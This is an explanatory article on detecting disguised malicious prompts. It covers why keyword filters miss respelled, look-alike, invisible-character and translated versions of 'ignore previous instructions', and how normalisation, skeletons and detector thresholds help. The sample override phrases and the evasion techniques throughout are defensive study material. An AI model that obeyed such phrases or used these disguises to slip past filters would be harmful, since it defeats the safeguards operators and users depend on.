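# Detecting malicious prompts that are respelled, disguised or translated

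## Why keyword filters miss rewritten prompts, and how detectors are scored

Malicious-prompt detection screens text before a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) acts on it. A malicious prompt is text meant to make the model break its rules or its operator's instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security weaknesses in products built on language models to a design in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

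The term "malicious prompt" covers two overlapping categories, prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection is text that tries to replace or override the instructions an application gave its model. The attacker need not be the user, since the text can sit in a web page or an email that the model reads later, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a model to produce what its safety training refuses. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) separates the two because an injection can ask for something innocent, such as making a summarising bot print the word "Injected". It counts any prompt without an injection as benign, even one that asks for something harmful, so flagging a jailbreak that contains no injection is a false positive. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which definition each one used.

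A detector checks the user's text before it reaches the model. If the detector flags the text, the application blocks it and returns a refusal. Otherwise the text goes to the model unchanged. The developer of a single application can install a detector, or the company that runs the model can put one in front of all its customers' traffic. The company's job is harder because its detector must also avoid flagging a huge volume of ordinary chat. Agents, models that call tools such as email search or a calendar, need another checkpoint between the tools and the model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies detectors at that checkpoint, where a flag means the agent loses the tool's output or stops to ask a human.

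The check that needs the least computing is a keyword filter, which flags text containing listed words, phrases or patterns. A guard model is a separate model that labels a prompt or reply safe or unsafe. According to *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), rules run fast but handle new attacks poorly, trained classifiers capture more complex patterns but need a lot of training data, and large models acting as judges detect attacks well but need considerable computing.

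### What the filter compares

The *Injection Pattern Detector* is a keyword filter in PromptShield, a software tool with the same name as the benchmark by Jacob and colleagues. Its documentation lists "ignore previous instructions" among the phrases that attackers use, and describes the detector as deterministic, explainable and fast. These are real advantages. An operator can see exactly which phrase set off an alarm, and the same text will set it off every time.

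The simplest filter stores only that one phrase. It converts the incoming text to lower case and compares the phrase with the start of the text, character by character. If any character differs, it moves along by one character and tries again, until it finds a match or reaches the end of the text.

The filter compares two numbers at each step. Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, assigns every character a number called its code point. Latin "o" is 111 and the Cyrillic letter "о", which most fonts draw identically, is 1086, so the filter treats them as different characters. The table shows where the comparison first fails when the text starts with each version of the phrase.

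| Incoming text | First mismatch with the stored phrase | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| ignore previous instructions | none | yes |
| ignоre previous instructions (Cyrillic "о") | 4th character: 1086 where the filter expects 111 | no |
| 1gn0re previous instructions | 1st character: 49 (the digit 1) where it expects 105 | no |
| ignora las instrucciones anteriores | 6th character: 97 ("a") where it expects 101 ("e") | no |

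Twenty-seven characters out of twenty-eight can agree and the answer is still no. An exact match has no notion of "nearly".

The model handles the same text differently. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, chunks that are often whole common words, and swaps each chunk for a number from a fixed vocabulary. An everyday word such as "ignore" may well be one token. With a Cyrillic letter or a digit inside, it usually falls apart into several shorter ones. So the model's input changes too, but the model has no stored phrase to match it against. It works from all the tokens together, and its training text contained plenty of misspellings, digit-for-letter writing and Spanish. It will often respond to the altered phrase much as it would to the plain one. (Not always. A prompt can be so garbled that the model makes nothing of it either, in which case the attack fails without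 any help from the filter.)

The attacker exploits the fact that the filter compares codes while the model recovers meaning. Trained detectors can have a milder form of this problem. Jiang and colleagues argue that models can generally process text in many languages, but that their weak point is the safety decision. Developers mostly train that decision in one language, so it relies on that language's surface patterns.

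### Three kinds of change, three remedies

The altered phrases in the table all defeat the filter, but they need different repairs.

Replacing a letter with a look-alike changes its character code but not its appearance. A filter can handle this by converting every character to a standard form before comparing, so that Cyrillic "о" and Latin "o" become the same character. Unicode publishes a table for this conversion, and the converted string is called a skeleton. With a good table, the method works without any understanding of the text.

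Attackers can visibly change a prompt's spelling by replacing letters with digits, dropping letters or inserting punctuation. A table of look-alike characters helps only partly, because the reader has to guess what some characters mean. A "1" might stand for "i" or "l", or it might just be the number one. The defender can try to decode the text back into ordinary words, or can measure how many three-character sequences it shares with known attacks (trigram similarity) instead of looking for exact matches.

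Translation replaces the words themselves, so no rule about characters can match "anteriores" to "previous". The defender needs a phrase list in Spanish, a translation step before the filter, or a method that compares meaning. One such method uses embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Another is a classifier trained on several languages.

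Rewording a phrase in plain English also evades an exact match and, like translation, preserves only the meaning. *Beyond Pattern Matching (2026)* tested a filter toolkit on three published collections of attacks that had not been used to design it. The results converged on a ceiling of 35 to 45% for pattern matching against subtle indirect injections.

Each of these repairs makes the filter match more text, some of it harmless. Even the exact filter flags a student who asks what "ignore previous instructions" means. Converting digits to letters makes some part numbers look like words, and when a filter compares meanings, an article about prompt injection can look much like an attack. Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how many more attacks it catches and how many more harmless prompts it flags.

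### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates measure a detector's performance. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious prompts that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Most misreadings of detector results come from forgetting that these rates have different denominators.

An exact-match filter either flags a prompt or doesn't. Most other detectors give each prompt a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a prompt counts as malicious. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more malicious prompts. Jacob and colleagues measured this tradeoff in Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the injections in their test (its recall) and flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts (its false positive rate). Lowering the false positive rate to about 1% required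 a threshold of 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.8%.

A sensible way to choose a detector's threshold is to start with how many false alarms are acceptable. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally. You run the detector on a set of harmless prompts, sort the scores and, for a false positive budget of 1%, set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those prompts exceed. You then measure recall at that threshold.

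Why a budget as tight as 1%? Suppose 1,000,000 prompts pass through a detector and 0.1% of them are malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious prompts and 999,000 harmless ones. Suppose the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which sounds excellent. It raises 900 correct alarms. It also raises 9,990 false ones, because 1% of 999,000 is a large number. The share of alarms that are right is

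900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%.

Eleven out of every twelve alarms are triggered by someone who did nothing wrong. When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate. Catching all 1,000 attacks would raise that share to only 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% at the same 90% recall would raise it to 47%.

This doesn't show up in test sets, because their makers fill them with attacks. In the pooled test of *From Detection to Decision (2026)*, 88.2% of the items were attacks. With that mixture, the same detector from the example would be right in more than 99% of its alarms.

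False alarms do more harm when a detector screens repeatedly, because an agent may call several tools in one task and a single false alarm can end the task. Liu found that PIGuard, a 2025 detector, flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs at its default threshold on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. These false alarms stopped 59.8% of the tasks. A message confirming a password update triggered one of them.

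### Why AUC is not enough

Many papers summarise a detector with the AUC, a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It is useful for comparing methods, but it averages over the whole curve, including thresholds at which the detector flags a third or half of all harmless prompts. No operator would use those thresholds, and a detector with a decent AUC can still have poor recall at the low false positive rates an operator needs.

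Here are some results from the benchmark by Jacob and colleagues. The last two rows show results for their detector, built on two sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of Google language models.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| FLAN-T5-base version | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
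| FLAN-T5-large version | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |

Prompt Guard has a higher AUC than InjecGuard, and the large FLAN-T5 has a higher AUC than the base one, but at a 1% false-positive rate InjecGuard and the base FLAN-T5 catch more attacks. Jacob and colleagues' strongest detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 65.3% at 0.1%. The detection rates for every detector in the comparison are somewhat inflated because Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the same data they tested on. They acknowledge that they should have used separate data.

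Tehabsim and colleagues found a wider gap between AUC and the share of attacks caught in detectors that use a model's internal signals. Across four such detectors and four language models, average AUC reached 0.962, yet no pairing of detector and model caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at a 1% false-positive budget. Translated prompts were among the worst cases. On Llama 2, one detector had an AUC of 0.902 on attacks in Zulu but caught only 3.4% of them at a looser 5% budget. Most of these attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few unusual harmless ones that set the threshold.

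Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is a better measure, but it still depends on the texts used for testing. In Liu's study, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections at that rate on one benchmark and 2.1% on AgentDojo. Liu traces the difference to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 full inputs from the benchmark where it did well. The false-positive rate can also rise on new texts. Tehabsim and colleagues set a detector's threshold for 5% false positives on curated instructions, then ran it on prompts from real users. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the model.

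### How much of the research is in English

Most published scores are based on English texts. Jacob and colleagues trained their detector on 20,000 examples, all in English, so its 94.8% score doesn't measure how well it would do on the Spanish line in the first table.

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) measured the imbalance by reviewing nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. They counted 6 English-only papers and 1 other in 2020, and 118 English-only papers and 35 others in 2024, so the gap grew from 5 papers to 83. Even Chinese, which has plenty of text and researchers, received about a tenth of the attention that English did.

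In the 2024 counts, 118 of 153 papers, or about 77%, were English-only. That is well below the figure in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026), which cites the survey as showing that over 90% of publications ignore other languages.

Yong and colleagues also found that 50.6% of the English-only papers never name the language they studied. Readers often have to infer from the examples that nobody tested the results in other languages. The survey covered conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main body for language-processing research, so it leaves out work that appeared only at security or general machine-learning venues. A later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages (2026)*, found English still dominant across benchmarks, alignment methods and attack studies, even though it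 excluded papers that dealt only with English.

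## Unicode normalisation and look-alike characters

A keyword filter misses "ignоre" with a Cyrillic "о" unless it converts both the text and the stored phrase to a common form before comparing them. This takes no training data and very little computing. A filter needs two conversions, both of which Unicode supplies. Normalisation merges different encodings of the same letter, and the confusables table groups different letters that look alike. The table is harder to use on prompts because the Unicode Consortium designed it for names such as web addresses and usernames, which are far shorter and follow stricter rules.

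### What normalisation repairs

Unicode often allows several encodings of one character. "é" can be the single code point 233, or a plain "e" (101) followed by a combining accent (769). The two look the same to readers, but an exact comparison fails. Unicode has four normalisation forms, each of which uses one encoding consistently. NFD splits accented letters into parts, and NFC splits them and then rejoins them. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace compatibility variants, which are characters that Unicode records as styled or alternative versions of other characters, such as the full-width letters that appear alongside Chinese and Japanese text.

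| Form | "é" becomes | Full-width "ｉ" (65353) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | 101, 769 | 65353 |
| NFC | 233 | 65353 |
| NFKD | 101, 769 | 105 |
| NFKC | 233 | 105 |

NFKC is the form that matters most to a filter. The program first replaces every character with its listed decomposition, repeating this until nothing more splits. It then sorts the accents on each letter into a fixed order. Finally, it joins each letter and its accents into a single character where Unicode has one. The first step removes the disguise, turning full-width "ｉｇｎｏｒｅ" into "ignore", and it does the same for the word written in Unicode's bold mathematical alphabet. This is why the developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, recommends NFKC as the first step in checking usernames.

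The conversion also removes formatting that sometimes carries meaning. NFKC turns "10²" into "102", which is a different number. A filter should therefore normalise a copy of the text, run its comparison on the copy and pass the original to the model.

All four normalisation forms leave Cyrillic "о" (1086) unchanged. Unicode lists no decomposition for it because it is a letter of another alphabet, not a variant of Latin "o". The same is true of Greek omicron. This is right for text in general, since people writing in Russian don't want a third of their letters replaced with Latin ones, but it means that normalisation alone can't undo the substitution.

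### Invisible characters

An attacker can also insert invisible characters without changing any letters. A zero-width space (U+200B) between the "g" and the "n" of "ignore" prevents an exact match, and NFKC doesn't remove it. Unicode marks such characters with a property called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, so a filter can use that property to find and delete them instead of keeping its own list.

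Deleting invisible characters can damage text that people will read. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), Unicode Technical Standard #39 (UTS #39), gives the example of a Persian letter sequence that means "names of", but means "a letter" when it contains a zero-width non-joiner. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without that character. In Sinhala, the first syllable of "Sri Lanka" looks unacceptable without a zero-width joiner. Emoji also use invisible characters, such as the variation selector placed after a symbol to choose its plain or colourful version.

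The solution is again to strip these characters from a copy of the prompt. The two Persian words become identical in that copy, but this doesn't affect a search for an English phrase. A filter with Persian phrases in its list has to strip the characters from those phrases too, or they will stop matching ordinary Persian text.

A detector can count an invisible character as evidence in itself when it appears where it can have no purpose. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed a definition of such "misplaced" characters to the committee that decides on changes to Unicode. It covers a variation selector that doesn't directly follow a character it could modify, and a Korean filler character with no Korean letter next to it. Tag characters are misplaced anywhere outside certain emoji. The same invisible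 character twice in a row is almost always misplaced. Under the proposal, software would show misplaced characters as a missing-glyph box instead of hiding them. The proposal lists prompt injection among the attacks they enable.

Version 18.0 of the Unicode Standard, released in September 2026, has clearer rules on variation selectors and recommends making improper ones visible. The Unicode Consortium explained in the blog posts headed *ICU 79 Released* (2026) that it did this because research had shown that runs of invisible selectors can be used to attack AI applications. A run of selectors doesn't prove an attack, however. Freytag and colleagues wrote their proposal because there were plans for outside specifications to use the selectors to hide metadata in ordinary text. A check for runs of selectors would also flag text that carries such metadata.

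Stacked accents cause a similar mismatch, but they are visible. UTS #39 suggests an optional check that rejects text with the same accent twice in a row or more than four accents in a row. Neither NFKC nor the skeleton method described next removes accents, so matching "ignóre" to "ignore" requires a separate step that does.

### Skeletons and the confusables table

UTS #39 includes a data file, confusables.txt, that covers look-alikes such as the Cyrillic "о". Each line gives a character and its prototype, the character or sequence that represents a group of look-alikes. For example, the line for Cyrillic "с" reads "0441 ; 0063 ; MA", where 0441 and 0063 are the hexadecimal code points of Cyrillic "с" and Latin "c", and "MA" is left over from older versions. Some prototypes are longer than one character, such as "oe" for "œ".

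Replacing characters with their prototypes produces the string's skeleton. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from accents.
2. Delete every character that has the ignorable property.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character with no entry in the table stays as it is.
4. Convert to NFD again, because the replacements may themselves need splitting or sorting.

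Here is the procedure on "ignоre" with one Cyrillic letter.

| Step | Code points |
|---|---|
| Incoming text | 105, 103, 110, 1086, 114, 101 |
| After NFD | 105, 103, 110, 1086, 114, 101 |
| After deleting ignorable characters | 105, 103, 110, 1086, 114, 101 |
| After replacing by prototypes | 105, 103, 110, 111, 114, 101 |
| After NFD again | 105, 103, 110, 111, 114, 101 |

Only the third step changes the word here, though the second would have removed a zero-width space if the word had also contained one. The result is identical to the skeleton of the plain word "ignore", and UTS #39 defines two strings as confusable when their skeletons are identical.

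The current version of the standard, 18.0.0, adds a stage before these four. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so a line that mixes them with Latin can show characters in a different order from how the computer stores them. Two strings stored in different orders can then look the same. The extra stage puts the characters into display order before the replacement starts. Implementers may skip it for left-to-right text with no letters from a right-to-left script, so it does not change "ignоre".

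The stored phrase has to go through the same procedure as the incoming text, because the procedure can change even plain English. A worked example in UTS #39 turns the digit "1" into a lower-case "l". paultendo notes that capital "I" also becomes "l", because the two are hard to tell apart in many fonts. The skeleton of "Ignore previous instructions" is therefore "lgnore previous instructions", starting with a lower-case L. A filter that compares the skeleton of the incoming text with the raw phrase would miss the attack even in its ordinary spelling.

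Converting everything to lower case first avoids that failure but creates a smaller one. Someone can type a lower-case "l" in place of the capital "I" in "Ignore". Lower-casing leaves "lgnore" unchanged, so it doesn't match "ignore". A filter can catch this by keeping the original case and storing two skeletons, one for "ignore" and one for "Ignore".

Pairs such as "rn" and "m" cause even more trouble. Each line of the table replaces a single character, so the table can only make the two match by turning "m" into "rn". This also changes any stored phrase that contains an "m". A programmer who reads the skeletons in a log will find odd spellings, which they should leave unchanged.

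Skeletons are for comparison only. UTS #39 warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers" and describes the output as a hodgepodge of different scripts. If a filter passed skeletons on to the model, a customer's question about invoice 11 would arrive as a question about invoice "ll". The Consortium may also give a character a different prototype in a later version. If a filter keeps its old stored skeletons after an update, it compares them with skeletons made from a different table, and some phrases can stop matching without any error message. The standard tells implementers to recompute stored skeletons with every update.

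### Checking for mixed alphabets

A filter can also catch the Cyrillic "о" in "ignоre" without a table of look-alikes, by detecting that the word mixes two scripts. A script is a set of letters such as Latin, Cyrillic or Greek, and Unicode records which scripts each character belongs to. UTS #39's mixed-script test checks whether all the characters in a string share at least one script. If they don't, the string is mixed. In "ignоre", five letters belong to Latin and one belongs only to Cyrillic, so they have no script in common. Digits and punctuation are compatible with every script and don't affect the result.

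The same problem arises with variable names in programming languages. In *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, rurban lists three languages that use the mixed-script approach successfully: Java, Rust and cperl, a variant of Perl. GCC's developers were trying out skeletons at the time.

Prompts are harder to check than variable names because people mix scripts in them for good reasons. A filter that tests whole sentences for mixed scripts would flag "Translate привет into English", but one that tests each word separately would not, because each word uses only one script. Some legitimate words still fail the word-by-word test, such as "Tシャツ", the Japanese for T-shirt, which combines a Latin letter with Japanese characters.

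UTS #39 handles such cases with six restriction levels, from strictest to loosest:

1. ASCII-Only allows just unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation.
2. Single Script allows any string that passes the mixed-script test.
3. Highly Restrictive also allows Latin together with Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing.
4. Moderately Restrictive also allows Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek.
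5. Minimally Restrictive allows any mixture of scripts.
6. Unrestricted allows characters that the application would normally keep out of names altogether.

"Tシャツ" passes at level 3, while "ignоre" passes only at level 5. A filter that flags words that need level 5 or higher would separate the two, but it would also flag "β-carotene", a physics student's "Δx", and "Toys-Я-Us", which is one of the standard's examples.

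The exception for Cyrillic and Greek doesn't cover every alphabet with Latin look-alikes. A table of look-alikes on a mailing list of IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, lists one Armenian letter as not reliably distinct from Latin "h" and another as hard to tell from "g". Armenian combined with Latin passes at level 4. The plain mixed-script test would catch that combination, but it would also flag every "Tシャツ".

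Every restriction level except ASCII-Only allows a word written entirely in one look-alike script. The standard's example is "ѕсоре", which is written in Cyrillic letters but looks like the English word "scope". It passes as single-script, but its skeleton still matches the English word's.

The table below sets the methods side by side.

| Disguise | NFKC | Skeleton comparison | Mixed-script test on the word |
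|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width or mathematical letters | restores the word | depends on which variants the table lists | no alarm |
| Cyrillic "о" in "ignore" | no change | match | alarm |
| Zero-width space in "ignore" | no change | match | no alarm |
| Digit 1 for the "i" of "ignore" | no change | matches "Ignore" but not "ignore" | no alarm |
| "scope" wholly in Cyrillic letters | no change | match | no alarm |

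The result in the fourth row is accidental, because the mapping table happens to give "1", "l" and capital "I" the same prototype. Decoding digits properly requires a separate method.

Flagging every word that has a look-alike in another script might close the last gap, but UTS #39 cautions that this would also flag many legitimate words, because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other. It suggests checking the context instead. In its example, "circle" belongs before ".com", while its Cyrillic look-alike belongs before the Russian ending ".рф". In a prompt, the neighbouring words can provide this context. A Cyrillic word whose skeleton spells "scope" is unremarkable in a Russian paragraph but suspicious in the middle of an English sentence.

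### Using NFKC and the table together

A filter has to apply both NFKC and the confusables table to catch full-width letters as well as Cyrillic look-alikes. The skeleton procedure uses NFD, which doesn't replace compatibility variants, and paultendo notes that UTS #39 doesn't specify how the table should work with NFKC. He compared them on the Unicode 16.0 data and found 31 characters that NFKC and the table convert to different letters or digits.

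The clearest case is "ſ", the long s of eighteenth-century printing. The look-alike table maps it to "f" because the two look similar, while NFKC maps it to "s", the letter it represents. The filter therefore finds "inſtructions" only if NFKC runs first and turns it into "instructions". If the table is applied first, the word becomes "inftructions", and no later step can recover the "s".

The other 30 are styled versions of plain characters: 16 capital I's, seven zeros and seven ones. The table maps the I's and ones to "l" and the zeros to "o", whereas NFKC followed by lower-casing gives "i", "1" and "0". The 23 I's and ones conflict only in systems that convert to lower case between NFKC and the table, or that remove plain letters and digits from the table, as paultendo's does. If a filter runs NFKC, keeps upper case and then applies the whole table, a bold "I" becomes a plain "I" and then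 "l", the same result as using the table alone, and a bold "1" also becomes "l".

Running NFKC first is the safe order in either case, because it converts the characters that the 31 entries apply to before the table is used. If the table is applied first, or NFKC is not used at all, those entries give wrong results wherever a character's meaning matters. In Paultendo's example, "account10" with a mathematical "1" becomes "accountlo".

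He also uses NFKC to shrink the table. Of about 6,565 entries, his script keeps the 605 for characters that NFKC leaves unchanged and that look like a Latin letter or digit. He adds eight for small capitals that the table lacks, and his library rejects any username containing one of the 613 characters. This rule suits a site whose usernames are all in Latin letters, but on a chatbot it would block almost everyone who writes in Russian or Greek. A prompt filter has to convert the characters and compare the result instead of banning them.

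### Tests of the translit library

*Adversarial-Text Defense*, a documentation page for the text-cleaning library translit, reports a benchmark of these conversions titled "Fire Extinguishers Full of Gasoline". Translit uses the confusables table. The page doesn't say who ran the benchmark, and translit is one of the tools compared and came first on look-alike letters, so the figures are best read as a developer's account of its own product.

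The study tested eight text-cleaning tools, two separate implementations of the confusables mapping and seven plain Unicode normalisation baselines against six kinds of disguise. It measured the effect on two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa-base, and produced 435,864 observations. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews, spotted toxic comments and sorted news by topic, but they weren't tested on detecting malicious prompts.

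Its main measure is exact match recovery, or XMR. Take a text t, disguise it with a corruption C and clean the result with a tool P. Then clean the undisguised text with the same tool and see whether the two outputs are identical:

XMR = (number of texts for which P(C(t)) = P(t)) / (number of texts).

Comparing with P(t) rather than t is fair to tools that also alter clean text, for instance by removing accents. It also suits a phrase filter, which converts both its phrases and the text it checks. But a tool that deleted every character would score a perfect 1, because two empty outputs always match. XMR therefore has to be read alongside a measure of what survives the cleaning, which the three classification tasks provide.

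Plain normalisation gave no defence against look-alike letters and almost none against the other disguises. This is consistent with the standard's treatment of Cyrillic "о". In a statistical test, ftfy, a library that repairs text garbled by encoding errors, was equivalent to doing nothing for all six disguises, within a margin of 0.05.

Tools such as unidecode, which convert other alphabets to Latin by sound, reached an XMR of about 0.49 on look-alike letters, while translit, which converts by appearance, reached 1.000. A tool that converts by sound can get about half of them right because some look-alikes also sound like the letters they replace. Cyrillic "о" both looks and sounds like "o", so either approach repairs "ignоre". Cyrillic "р" looks like "p" but sounds like "r", so if it replaces the first letter of "previous", conversion by appearance restores the word and conversion by sound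 gives "rrevious".

The perfect score shows that translit applies the confusables table correctly, but it is weak evidence that the library can handle look-alikes outside the table. The test used 17 pairs of Latin and Cyrillic letters and 19 Greek ones, all from that table, which is built into translit.

Unidecode turned some invisible characters into visible letters, which put stray fragments into the text, and classification accuracy fell significantly (p = 6.9 × 10⁻⁹). A filter that runs unidecode first could miss a phrase that deleting the invisible characters would have recovered.

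A pipeline that kept upper case fully restored the classifiers' accuracy, while one that converted text to lower case lost 3.4 percentage points on models that distinguish the two cases. Lower-casing doesn't harm a keyword filter, apart from the trouble with "I" and "l", but it may make a trained classifier less accurate.

When the testers converted look-alike letters in genuine Cyrillic text to Latin, a model built for Cyrillic text fell to nearly chance level, because the conversion garbles words. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, becomes "cop", and longer words end up in a mix of the two alphabets. The same happens to Greek. Translit's documentation recommends converting towards whichever script dominates the text, and the library has a setting for Cyrillic.

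That advice protects Russian readers' text, but the filter's designer still has to decide how to convert messages that mix scripts. In a long Russian message with one English sentence, Cyrillic dominates, and converting towards Cyrillic would scramble the English. The filter can avoid this by choosing the direction for each word, or by checking two copies, one converted to Cyrillic and the other to Latin. A keyword filter can check the second copy with little extra computation. A Russian phrase list still works on text converted to Latin if the stored phrases are converted the same way, but a classifier trained on ordinary Russian should get the unmodified text.

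Translit offers several ready-made pipelines, but their names don't reliably indicate which steps they include. The strip_obfuscation pipeline runs NFKC first, removes stacked accents, direction controls and zero-width characters, and then applies the confusables table. The security_clean pipeline lists no step for zero-width characters.

### What the table leaves out

The Consortium collected the confusables partly by running programs over many fonts to find characters with identical shapes, and partly from volunteers, including native speakers of many languages. It dropped pairs that were always distinct at normal sizes. The resulting table depends on the fonts used. According to UTS #39, the collectors concentrated on characters that applications allow in names, and the scripts of South and Southeast Asia still need attention. The table also can't represent two sequences that look the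 same when none of their individual characters do. On some common platforms, the Tamil word "shri" has two such spellings.

Characters resemble each other to different degrees, but any table of look-alikes has to classify each pair as alike or not. The IANA list describes Latin "i" as identical to its Cyrillic counterpart, "l" as frequently identical and "h" as not always distinct. UTS #39 makes confusability transitive, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, the table treats A and C as alike whether or not a reader would. The standard's test is designed to be simple and fast, even though it will sometimes be overly inclusive.

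Estimates of how many look-alikes are missing from confusables.txt vary widely. *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, also by paultendo, ranks unlisted characters by how closely their images match those of Latin letters. Of the 793, 377 resemble "l", "i" or "j", since a vertical stroke is easy to duplicate. The closest match, an ancient Roman letter form, scored 0.998 against "l" on a scale where 1 means identical images. Some comparisons are between different fonts, so a reader may never see the two shapes side by side. Translit's documentation cites a 2020 study by Deng and colleagues that used deep learning to find more than 8,000 look-alikes. About 89% of the letters among them aren't in confusables.txt.

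Even a longer table would probably be incomplete, because an attack on a language model can use substitute letters that don't look like the originals. Someone registering a fake bank's web address has to fool a human eye, so only near-perfect copies will do. According to the translit page, registered look-alike addresses mostly change a single Latin letter, which the table handles well. Someone attacking a language model has to get past the filter and still be understood by the model, so a substitute letter only has to leave the word recoverable from its context. This applies most clearly when the attacker writes in a web page or document that only software reads.

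Translit's documentation cites BitAbuse, a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues of disguised words in real phishing messages. Looking characters up in a table restored about 35% of the altered words, while a model that used the surrounding text restored about 96%.

### Repair by a language model

A language model can restore a disguised word much as a reader does, by working out which word fits the context. Unlike a fixed mapping, it doesn't need an entry for each odd character, and it can choose between two possible readings of the same symbol.

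One way to score such a repair is to take the cosine similarity between the restored text and the original. Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers, here representing the two texts, and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. A score of 0.96, for example, would not mean that the model caught 96% of attacks.

A restored prompt can be very similar to the original text even when detection fails. Suppose a hundred-word message contains one disguised "ignore", and the model restores everything else but gets that word wrong. The similarity score is still high, but the keyword filter misses the phrase. A clumsy restoration with a lower score, on the other hand, may recover the one phrase the filter matches. Similarity scores also don't measure false positives. Measuring detection would require running a detector on restored prompts, both malicious and harmless.

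Restoring text with a model also carries a risk that lookup tables don't. The model has to read the attacker's text, so a prompt injection can target it before the text reaches the detector. The model may follow the injected instruction, or rewrite it into something harmless that the detector then passes. A table lookup takes microseconds and isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, which is a good reason to run it first and keep model-based repair for text that still looks garbled.

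## Leetspeak, inserted symbols and wrong keyboard layouts

Leetspeak replaces letters with digits or symbols, as in "1gn0r3" for "ignore". Unicode's tables can record that a Cyrillic "о" looks like a Latin "o", because the resemblance holds wherever the letter appears. They can't turn "1gn0r3" back into "ignore", because a "3" can also be an ordinary digit in a price or date, and only the surrounding text shows whether it stands for "e".

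The same problem arises when someone puts full stops or spaces between the letters of a word, or types with the wrong keyboard layout. Russian speakers often switch their keyboards between Latin and Cyrillic. Someone who means to type "привет" (hello) but forgets to switch gets "ghbdtn", which uses the same keys but contains only ordinary Latin letters.

A defender can try to undo such changes before comparing the text with known attacks, or train a guard model on altered text so that it can detect attacks without decoding them.

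### Decoding digits into letters

The simplest decoder is a substitution table. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), which describes a system for finding toxic messages in game chat, uses one that turns 1 into "i", 3 into "e", 4 into "a", 5 into "s" and 7 into "t". If 0 were also turned into "o", the table would change "1gn0r3" back to "ignore" in a single pass.

A decoding table that maps each digit to only one letter fails when the writer meant a different letter. Leetspeak users write "leet" as "1337", which a table that reads 1 as "i" decodes as "ieet". *Broken-Token* (2025), a study of disguised prompts, uses a mapping that writes both "i" and "l" as 1, and notes that leetspeak has no standard encoding. A digit can also stand for a sound, as in "d8ing" ("dating"), an example from *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), which examines the gaming platform's chat filter. The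 mapping in *Broken-Token* pairs 8 with "b", so reversing it would produce "dbing".

A decoder can instead try every reading. If a 1 can mean "i" or "l", then "a11" has four readings: "aii", "ail", "ali" and "all". In general, a string with k ambiguous characters, each with m possible readings, has

m × m × … × m = m^k

readings. A dictionary would eliminate "aii", but "ail" and "all" are both words and Ali is a name. If a 1 can also be just the number one, m rises to 3. Ten such digits then have 3^10 = 59,049 readings.

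A filter can avoid listing all of these by replacing "1", "i" and "l" with one shared symbol in both the text and the stored phrases, much as a skeleton does for look-alikes. "a11" then matches "all" in a single comparison, but "fail" and "fall" also become identical. This can cause false alarms for single words. It hardly matters for a phrase as long as "ignore previous instructions", because harmless text will rarely match all 28 characters by accident.

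### Protecting real numbers

Decoding leetspeak damages text in which the digits are meant as numbers. The thaulab table, with an entry for 0 added, turns "gpt-4o" into "gpt-ao" and "Llama-3.1-70B" into "Llama-e.i-toB". The translit documentation uses these two model names to explain why the library doesn't decode leetspeak.

As with Unicode normalisation, the remedy is to decode only a copy made for matching. Different checks within a detector may need different copies. *Lightweight prompt injection detection for LLM applications*, a page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes a tool that decodes leetspeak before it looks for suspicious phrases. But it looks for SQL injection in the undecoded text, because decoding would destroy numeric patterns such as "1=1".

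### Removing inserted symbols

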